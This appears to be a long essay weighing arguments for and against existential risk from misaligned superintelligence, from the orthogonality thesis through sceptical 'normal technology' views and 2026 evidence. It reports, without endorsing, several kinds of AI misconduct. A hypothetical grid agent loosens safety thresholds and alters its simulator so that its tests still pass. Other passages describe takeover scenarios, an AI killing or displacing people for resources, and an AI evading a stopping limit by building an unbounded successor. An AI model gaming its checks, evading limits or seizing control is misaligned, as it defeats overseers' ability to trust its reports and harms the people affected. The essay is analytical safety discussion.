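The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence does not guarantee sensible aims. Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. An agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as it could. A superintelligent sand counter would have to understand tides, surveying instruments and the tourists who carry sand away in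 their shoes. It could know exactly what those tourists enjoy and fear, but it would use that knowledge only to improve its count.

Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, because the goal takes up memory. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible. He expected simple goals, such as counting sand, to be easier to install than human values.

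One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to believe that cruelty is wrong and act accordingly. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, the objection fails, but many philosophers think he was wrong, and Bostrom offered three replies that do not depend on Hume's view. First, moral beliefs might motivate an agent but be outweighed by a persistent, overriding desire, much as an addict's guilt can be outweighed by a craving. Second, an agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Third, engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, though it still steers events towards a particular result.

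Bostrom argued similarly that even if objective moral facts exist and would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This defence depends partly on how he defined intelligence, and it leaves open whether real minds tend to become kinder as they become more intelligent.

The thesis therefore establishes less than people sometimes claim. Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but he called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is automatically nice, including humans. He wanted a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, and he found it plausible only because governments would build such machines on purpose. His complaint is fair, because a claim about which minds are possible doesn't show how likely anyone is to build a bad one. Those who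 argue for worry have to explain how engineers who want a helpful machine could end up with one whose objective leaves people out.

### How an objective comes to leave people out

Misspecification happens when designers write down or reward the wrong thing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a system that chooses which posts or videos to show. Its owners want advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, varied content and a healthy community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and variety are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The owners reward what they can measure, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell link this practice to online clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation, which nobody asked for but the objective did not penalise.

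Designers can make the same mistake with more at stake. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The operator rewards it for fewer outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

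A small error in the reward can be enough to divert a machine from its intended goal. The central example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is an agent that must pass through an intermediate stage to reach its goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer also gives a small reward for being in the intermediate stage, an agent that maximises its average reward does best by staying there forever. Similarly, if a charity rewarded its staff a little for raising money, as well as for spending it well, they might keep raising money and never spend it.

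In misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct, but the system learns a goal that matches it only under the conditions of training. *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, an article in Skeptic magazine, illustrates this with a program that has seen only photographs of cats. The program cannot learn from them whether a cartoon cat should count as a cat, because both answers fit every photograph.

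In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent was still just as good at avoiding obstacles, but it went to the wrong place, even though it had been correctly rewarded for collecting the coin throughout training.

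Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), centered their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this kind of failure. They compared training with evolution, which gave people a liking for sweetness when sweet foods supplied energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Hiscott, 2025) describes the parallel for machines. Developers cannot directly install a wish to help people, so they reward outward signs such as human approval. An AI with more power than it had in training might drug people to make them express happiness, or pursue something stranger that resembles human flourishing as little as sucralose resembles sugar.

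CoinRun shows that this can happen in a small system, and sucralose shows that it can happen in a species, but neither lets us predict how far a large model's goals will drift from what its makers intended. A better reward would fix the grid agent, but the CoinRun agent needed to train on more varied levels.

### Why omission becomes harm

A machine whose objective leaves people out often affects them anyway, and can harm them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has explained that a system optimising a quantity that depends on only some features of the world will often push the other features to extreme values. The system does not dislike those features, but it will change them when that helps it optimise the quantity. If people care about one of them, they may find the result very bad.

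For example, suppose a machine divides ten units of land between x units of farms and y units of forest. People value both, but each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Let the true value be √x + √y, while the machine counts only x.

| Farms (x) | Forest (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

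If the land starts out mostly forest, the machine's first changes are improvements and please its owners. Value peaks at 4.47, when the land is split evenly between farms and forest. The machine keeps converting forest because each extra farm still raises its own score, and value falls to 3.16 by the time no forest is left. Converting the last unit lowers value by 0.84, more than converting the previous four units together. A weaker optimiser that left some forest standing would have done little damage, and good early results would not have warned the owners of the later loss.

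Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a more general result. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, as the ten units of land do. A machine that fully optimises any such objective will eventually push human utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one neglected attribute must be able to get bad enough to lower utility that far. The land example fails the second condition, because forest cannot drop below zero and value cannot drop below 3.16. In their recommendation system example, every pair of measures that the owners might have rewarded eventually left them worse off than at the start.

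The theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) depends heavily on its conditions. One NeurIPS reviewer restated it roughly as the claim that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. The NeurIPS meta-review also recorded doubts about how far the result applies to present-day settings. The paper itself finds that the harm disappears if the machine can hold every neglected attribute constant, though it is hard to design a machine that avoids disturbing things nobody has listed. It also finds that people can gain if they keep revising the objective, as long as the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for them to react and doesn't obstruct the revisions.

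Marklund and colleagues tried to measure how much a designer would have to specify. In their comparison, a humanoid robot with a random, untrained controller falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that skilfully maximises a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it fell below a threshold between those two levels, so on their definition the danger comes from competence rather than blundering.

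Marklund and colleagues' theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about human preferences that an objective must contain to be safe. The minimum is the product of two quantities. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the objective must list for at least one to be achievable. For the agent that maintains software, they suggested that a single outcome would take terabytes to pick out and that the objective would have to list perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, which is far more information than anyone could supply.

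The bound can be small. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where optimising a random objective scores about 0.001, and a capable agent could bring about any given outcome in one world out of a million. The formula requires only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. This requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or any particular outcome is far harder to achieve. The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Human preferences are much more regular, since anyone who objects to one kind of massacre will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues considered a version in which similar outcomes share a value and expected the difficulty to remain, but left a fuller treatment to later work. They also proved that a suitably restrained optimiser can do better than no optimiser, even with a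 crude objective, as the middle rows of the land example suggest.

### Atoms, sunlight and horses

The resource argument applies this reasoning to people. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky supposed that an AI had molecular nanotechnology, which would let it build things atom by atom, and could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Such an AI would not need robot armies or blackmail. People would survive only if its objective accounted for the effect of the rearrangement on them. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, likewise attributed the danger to competition for scarce resources that people need, rather than to malice.

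Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, addressed readers who wondered why a superintelligence wouldn't just mine asteroids. Living things contain energy, and an indifferent machine would collect it whenever the energy was worth more than the effort. It could use the Earth as well as the rest of the solar system. It could also kill people without touching them, since the Earth would freeze if the machine enclosed the Sun in solar collectors. Soares added that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that removing them might be easier than guarding against a rival. This reason applies even if human bodies and land are worth nothing to the machine.

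A machine might be dangerous even if its goal is modest and can be completed. The article in Skeptic gives the example of a machine whose only task is to put one strawberry on a plate. If the machine maximises the probability of success, it can always raise that probability slightly by checking again, and with enough ability it might seize the world's computers to do the checking. Designers could tell it to stop at 99 per cent, but it might reach 99 per cent most easily by building a second machine with no such limit. The example assumes a machine that maximises without restraint, and most software that people have found useful does not work that way.

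People's treatment of other species suggests how a stronger party acts when it is indifferent to a weaker one. Soares wrote that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's atoms into something more useful than a cow. Horses had a similar protection until engines replaced them. According to figures in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, the number of horses has fallen by 40 per cent worldwide since 1890 and by 90 per cent in Europe. Soares thought the remaining horses survive because some people like them. The figures also fit a milder conclusion, since the worldwide number is still more than half what it was in 1890, although the horses had no control over it.

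In *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If a superintelligence can choose freely how to achieve its goal, the best way will therefore seldom include people, unless the goal refers to them. This is why they treat human survival as the outcome that needs a special reason, though their critics have offered several such reasons.

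### The cost of sparing people

Christiano commented on Soares's post that a superintelligence would gain very little by killing people. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, and that it would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources in total. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, far less than people spend on protecting the environment and on honouring gods most of them do not believe in. Christiano argued that with so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources.

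In response to a similar point, Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight just because the amount is small. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence collecting the Sun's energy would lose only that share by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and he does not give that amount to everyone who asks, even though it is a tiny part of his wealth.

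The two positions are closer than they look, and their disagreement is over whether a superintelligence would care about people at all. A machine that gives people no weight will take the sunlight however little it gains, and Christiano doesn't deny this. But one that would give up a millionth of its resources for human survival will leave the gap, which takes less than a two-thousandth of that amount. Arnault's refusal shows that a low price is no reason to give. It doesn't show that wealthy agents care only about their wealth, and many of them give away far more than $77.

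Christiano still thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but he considered complete indifference a less likely cause than the alternatives. Rival AIs might take resources from people to win a war in which a lead of a few days could be decisive. A weaker AI might kill people during a takeover because it had no safer way to control them. Or an AI might have a particular plan for the Earth, such as turning it into a data centre. Another commenter estimated a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after taking over, and later lowered this to about 20 per cent. These estimates are rough intuitions from people who take the danger seriously but do not think extinction is nearly certain.

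### Whether trade would protect people

The economist Henry Thompson argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that the threat of punishment could deter a superintelligence from stealing even if it gave human welfare no weight. In Thompson's example, the superintelligence wants zinc that people own. It would most like to steal the zinc unpunished, but would rather buy it than be punished for stealing it, so it will buy if the threat is believable.

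Thompson then takes away people's advantages one at a time. If people cannot punish the machine but can move to a rival machine's territory, it will limit its theft to avoid driving them away. If there is no rival, it will behave like a patient autocrat and tax people at a moderate rate, because people who keep nothing produce little. If it has no long-term stake in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. It cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it may have to pay in advance. On this analysis, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the machine nor escape it, and the machine cares only about the near future.

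Each step depends on people producing something the machine cannot get more efficiently without them. Autocrats tax farmers because they cannot farm a whole country themselves. Soares expects a capable superintelligence to stop depending on people and to replace them with machines that are better trading partners, or with tools that need no payment.

Defenders of trade sometimes appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can produce 1,000 designs or 100 chairs in an hour, and a person can produce one design or one chair. The machine gives up ten designs for each chair it makes, while the person gives up only one, so both gain if the machine trades five designs for each of the person's chairs. But suppose the land and energy that support the person could instead run another copy of the machine,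 which would make 100 chairs in an hour rather than the person's one. Comparative advantage shows that trading with the person is better than having no dealings with them, but it doesn't compare trade with taking the person's land.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that trade adds no security of its own. An AI will trade with people who can already protect themselves, but if they can't, the resources they use are so valuable to it that a rebellion could be worth trying even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. Trade looks more promising with an AI that is strong enough to attempt a takeover but likely to fail, because it might accept a fair offer. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Transformer in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an agent with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left.

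A more exotic proposal is that an AI might spare people as a precaution because it could not tell whether it was in a simulation. People or aliens who had built friendly superintelligences could simulate an AI that believes it has defeated its makers, and reward it for treating them kindly. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, defends the idea and traces it to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, addressed a list of reasons for mercy to the machine itself. Soares replied to arguments of this kind that decision theory will not rescue us. These arguments require somebody, somewhere, to have built a superintelligence that cares about people.

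### Whether slight caring would be enough

Christiano thinks minds acquire preferences in messy ways, and that an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could accept an estimate of 50% for this, but not one as low as 10%. His argument does not require anyone to make a machine love humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI that cared slightly about people would probably care in the wrong way. An AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time today doesn't necessarily have values that are 95 per cent human, because its good behaviour may come from motives that would make it act differently once it has more options. They also expect its preferences to interfere with one another. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals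 alive, if they could. Similarly, an AI that liked having humans around might alter them to suit its other preferences.

Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to end. It might enforce the moral standards of the 2020s for ever, or decide that nematodes are people and build a paradise for them because they are the most numerous animals. They present these as illustrations, not predictions. They argue that only a small share of the things that could count as caring would lead to good outcomes.

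The examples are stronger evidence that an AI's slight concern for people could go wrong than that it usually would. They depend on an AI that can reshape the world at will but interprets a simple phrase much worse than present chatbots do. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that understanding a phrase is different from wanting what the speaker meant by it. They concede that an AI could in principle aim to do what people mean, which would avoid the need to list every human value, but they doubt that present training methods can produce such an aim.

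The dispute is also partly about what counts as survival. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he counts as death. He has said he gives little thought to whether a few people might live on in a small reserve, because he cares more about losing the rest of the universe. One commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, and that warnings should be accurate about this.

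Reviewers of the 2025 book tend to accept the resource argument but question the claims around it. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, calls the resource argument the strongest part of the book and agrees that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish for people to live happily would mean "game over". A review in Lawfare judges the central thesis unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. In critiques listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call the book's scenarios unfalsifiable, and Joe Carlsmith asks how human-like a safe AI's motives need to be.

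Carlsmith's question matters because people already differ in their values and mostly manage to live together. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* points out that nobody knows how large a gap in values would be fatal, or whether training could bring an AI within the normal range of human values. It also notes that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which pursue profit and disregard much else, yet have not destroyed humanity. A partial answer is that corporations consist of people who need air and food and can refuse orders, a protection that would be missing from a company staffed entirely by machines.

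## The view that machine intelligence will meet limits of its own

The danger from an indifferent machine depends on the earlier premises that machines can go well beyond human intelligence and that intelligence gives power. Sceptics of these premises mostly accept that machines will keep improving, but they doubt that "more intelligent" has a clear meaning, or that a better mind could do much without energy, experiments, money and people's cooperation.

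### One scale or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence does not form the ladder people often imagine, with insects at the bottom, then chimpanzees, then humans, and machines about to climb past. On their account, a mind is generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a similar definition in 2007. There are countless possible goals and settings, and nobody has a neutral way to decide how much each one counts.

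Suppose a machine scores 90 for mathematics and 30 for handling objects, while a person scores 50 and 60. If both skills count equally, the machine is ahead by 60 to 55. If handling objects counts twice as much as mathematics, the person is ahead by 57 to 50, and neither weighting is the correct one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, a mixture of superhuman insight and errors that few people would make. We can therefore infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high IQ test score, and we can't conclude from a silly mistake that it lacks great ability. People can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but we still consider them generally intelligent.

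This objection weakens the idea of a single ladder of intelligence more than it weakens the argument that machines could be dangerous. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares minds field by field. If the machine in the example scored 90 and 70, it would outscore the person however the scores were weighted, so the comparison would not need a single scale. A machine could also be dangerous without leading in every field. One that was superb at planning and at breaking into computers could do great harm even if it could not do simple manual tasks.

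Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk often use "intelligence" in two senses. They define it as the ability to achieve goals in general, but support their claims with evidence about cognitive abilities, such as skill at Go. They then conclude that because machines will surpass people in cognitive abilities, they will surpass people at achieving goals. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two kinds of ability are different. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Bostrom's narrower definition of intelligence, as skill at prediction and planning, avoids this mistake, but the claim that intelligence leads to power then needs its own support.

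History supports that step less than people tend to assume. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average twenty-first-century American. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from the knowledge, tools and trading partners that his society gives him. The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar point in a 2017 essay, arguing that most of our intelligence lies in our civilisation, outside our brains.

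Grace adds that geniuses today live much like everyone else. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist of exceptional ability. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person might therefore speed up one research project, but it would not outdo a whole society.

The weak point in this comparison is that AI systems need not work alone. A hundred thousand copies of a model run by one company are more like the project's workforce than like von Neumann. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating. But the copies would still need the factories, the uranium and the government's money.

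### Energy and the laws of physics

Most estimates put the brain's power consumption at 15 to 20 watts, although Herculano-Houzel's figure of 516 kilocalories a day works out to 25. A single H100, Nvidia's leading AI processor of 2022, can draw 700 watts, and AI companies use tens of thousands of them. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of H100 time to train Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024. At 700 watts, that comes to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so training the model took as much energy as about 6,000 brains use in that time.

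Once trained, a model can use less energy to answer a request than a person's brain would. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds. Many of the answers would take a person longer than that to write. The energy used in training is also spread across users. If a hundred million people used the Llama model, each person's share would be 216 watt-hours, or about eleven hours of brain activity. Tasks that a model works on for days use far more energy. Their cost limits how many a company can run, but does not stop the model from being good at them.

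Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. An Nvidia H100 chip performs up to about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, which is 240 million times the minimum for one bit. An arithmetic operation erases many bits, but even if it erased 10,000, the chip would still use 24,000 times the minimum energy.

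If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, the figure Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation and is about 35 times as efficient as the chip. If it performs only 10^13, the low end of his main range, the chip is already more efficient.

Some problems would stay hard for a superintelligence, as they are for people, however fast its hardware. If the work needed to solve a problem doubles with every item added to it, a machine a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more items in the same time. Chaotic systems, such as the weather, are similarly hard to predict. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

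Vinding points to physical limits outside the computer. Most machines and energy-harvesting technology already work at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 40 per cent can double its efficiency only once, and one at 15 per cent only twice. This limits how much work each unit of energy can do, but there is far more energy to collect, since the Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much power from the Sun as civilisation uses. Vinding answers that new power plants must be built with the machines and energy that already exist, so his argument concerns the speed of growth more than its final extent.

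On the other side, *plenty of room above us* describes human ability as "a minor pit stop" on the way to the highest intelligence that physics permits. The energy figures support this for computing power, but they do not show that more computing power always leads to better decisions.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known sceptical account, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They focus on how capability turns into power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Growing capability may give AI systems power, and powerful systems may escape human control. People who fear superintelligence usually expect capable systems to become powerful, so they try to give powerful systems good goals. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather keep capable systems from acquiring much power.

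Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the claim that biology limits human ability. We have almost the same bodies and brains as our distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, which makes us superintelligent by comparison. We gained this power through tools, and AI is another tool. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those people.

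They admit that chess is an exception, because a grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they expect few important tasks to be like chess, since most do not need long calculations at high speed. When a task does need speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

Kapoor and Narayanan made two falsifiable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They were unimpressed by existing tests of persuasion. In one, the most that participants were asked to give up was a £20 bonus, which would go to charity, and people often give to charity without any persuasion from a machine.

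The prediction about forecasting depends on some error being irreducible. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given all the information anyone could have, an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. Chance accounts for 0.21 of that 0.22, so no intelligence, however great, could improve the expected score by more than 0.01.

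A small improvement in forecasting may still be worth a lot. Someone who thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening will accept 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster who buys the ticket makes an expected profit of 17 per cent. A machine that repeated this in many markets could make a lot of money from differences in accuracy that barely change a forecasting score.

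Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting ability, so we have no reason to think human forecasters are near the best possible. The two sceptics replied in a September 2025 restatement in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they had meant trained teams with good data and tools, and that better data or AI-assisted research would help people as well as machines. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the original condition about simple tools important, because a team that could copy the AI's forecast would never do worse than the AI, and the prediction could not be proved wrong.

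Grace uses "headroom" for the gap between the best human performance and the best possible. Noughts and crosses has none, and forks have little because they are already about 95 per cent as good as forks can be. She expects more headroom where thinking time is the bottleneck, and in contests where success means beating an opponent. She guesses that there is a lot overall. Persuasion, investment and war are all contests, so the tasks that matter most for power may be ones where a modest lead is enough to win.

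The partnership of people and AI could also become one-sided. Someone who cannot follow a machine's reasoning adds little by approving its conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that people who must approve every decision tend to start approving them automatically, which is one reason they prefer other kinds of oversight.

### Experiments and institutions

They argue that a new AI method must pass through several stages before it changes much. Companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can happen only so fast. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

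Learning from the real world is slow, too. The program AlphaZero took only hours to learn to play chess better than any person, because it could play against itself without restriction. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Kapoor and Narayanan add that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning its staff have never written it down. An AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies will not let AI developers run as many of these as they want.

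Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two years spent on thinking and eight on trials. Even if the thinking took no time, the drug would still take eight years, so development would be only 1.25 times as fast.

But a better mind might need fewer experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If it could identify half of the failures in advance, the number of trials for each successful drug would fall from ten to five and a half. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky made the much stronger claim that a superintelligence watching a film of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Considering a hypothesis is easier than knowing that it is true, though. Einstein published the theory in 1915, and astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to measure how the Sun's gravity bends starlight.

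Counts of users can make AI seem to have spread further than it has. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. That much use would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The September 2025 restatement in AI as Normal Technology adds that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Use has grown since then, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), but a weekly user may make only one request in a week.

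Tests can mislead in a similar way. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, which tests knowledge of the law much more than the judgment a lawyer needs. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

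Some critics think the comparison with electricity is misleading. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the two sceptics move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI resembles earlier technologies. The effects may be gradual only at first. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories they powered, an AI system might help to write the software, train the staff and draft the rules needed to adopt it. How much this would speed up adoption depends on how much of the delay comes from a shortage of skilled work.

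Many limits on what machine intelligence can achieve come from human institutions. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, because reform requires many parties to agree. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat advanced AI as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, that will dissolve such institutions. An AI could draft a perfect plan for modernising air traffic control without having any authority to carry it out. It might gain some authority if people came to rely on its advice, but Grace notes that people can refuse to give AI systems jobs, legal rights or wages. The money earned by AI work usually goes to the system's owners.

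The 2025 restatement admits that its thesis might be wrong, especially if AI becomes able to improve itself. Even then, the sceptics would expect many of the limits to hold, because better software doesn't remove limits that lie outside the AI system.

### The evidence of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can give even slightly better approximations than the standard ones, unless P equals NP. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that a researcher who had worked on the conjecture for years described the proof's construction as completely new. In November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the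 P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, came in the same month.

These results go beyond what the best individual mathematicians could do. Grace had already pointed out in a footnote that if nobody can solve a problem of a certain difficulty, society as a whole can't either, so the first AI to solve one surpasses everyone at once. People also contributed little to many of the results. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

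The same results show the unevenness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected. The model solved or made progress on 372 of the problems, about 9 per cent. OpenAI found a sign error and withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. People could still improve on some of the machines' work. After an internal Anthropic model found a faster method for two classic computing problems, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof.

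Even in mathematics, human institutions are struggling to keep up with AI. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC now requires a video of an author explaining each submission.

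A discovery in cryptography had a faster effect. HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so a system reduced from 128 bits to 64 becomes about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack harmed no one.

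The economy as a whole has changed much less. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reports that output per hour grew 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter. This growth was at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to its average since 1947. If AI were already transforming most work, the figure would probably be higher. It is good evidence that AI spreads slowly. But it is poor evidence about what the latest systems could do, because the quarter ended before the proofs appeared and most firms were using weaker models than the ones that produced them.

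AI models have also met limits in laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A trial of this size can miss a moderate benefit, and the models were over a year old by the end of 2026. The result still supports the point about tacit knowledge, since a novice with excellent written instructions may contaminate the sample anyway.

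Machines are therefore already better than the best people in some intellectual fields, but their effects on the world vary greatly by field. They have advanced fastest where a computer can easily check the answer. A proof checker can verify a theorem, and a cryptographer can test an attack on a computer, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that mathematics is one of the few fields that resemble chess. That would be consistent with their essay, but mathematics is such a large field that it is less reassuring than it was in 2025 to say that such fields are few.

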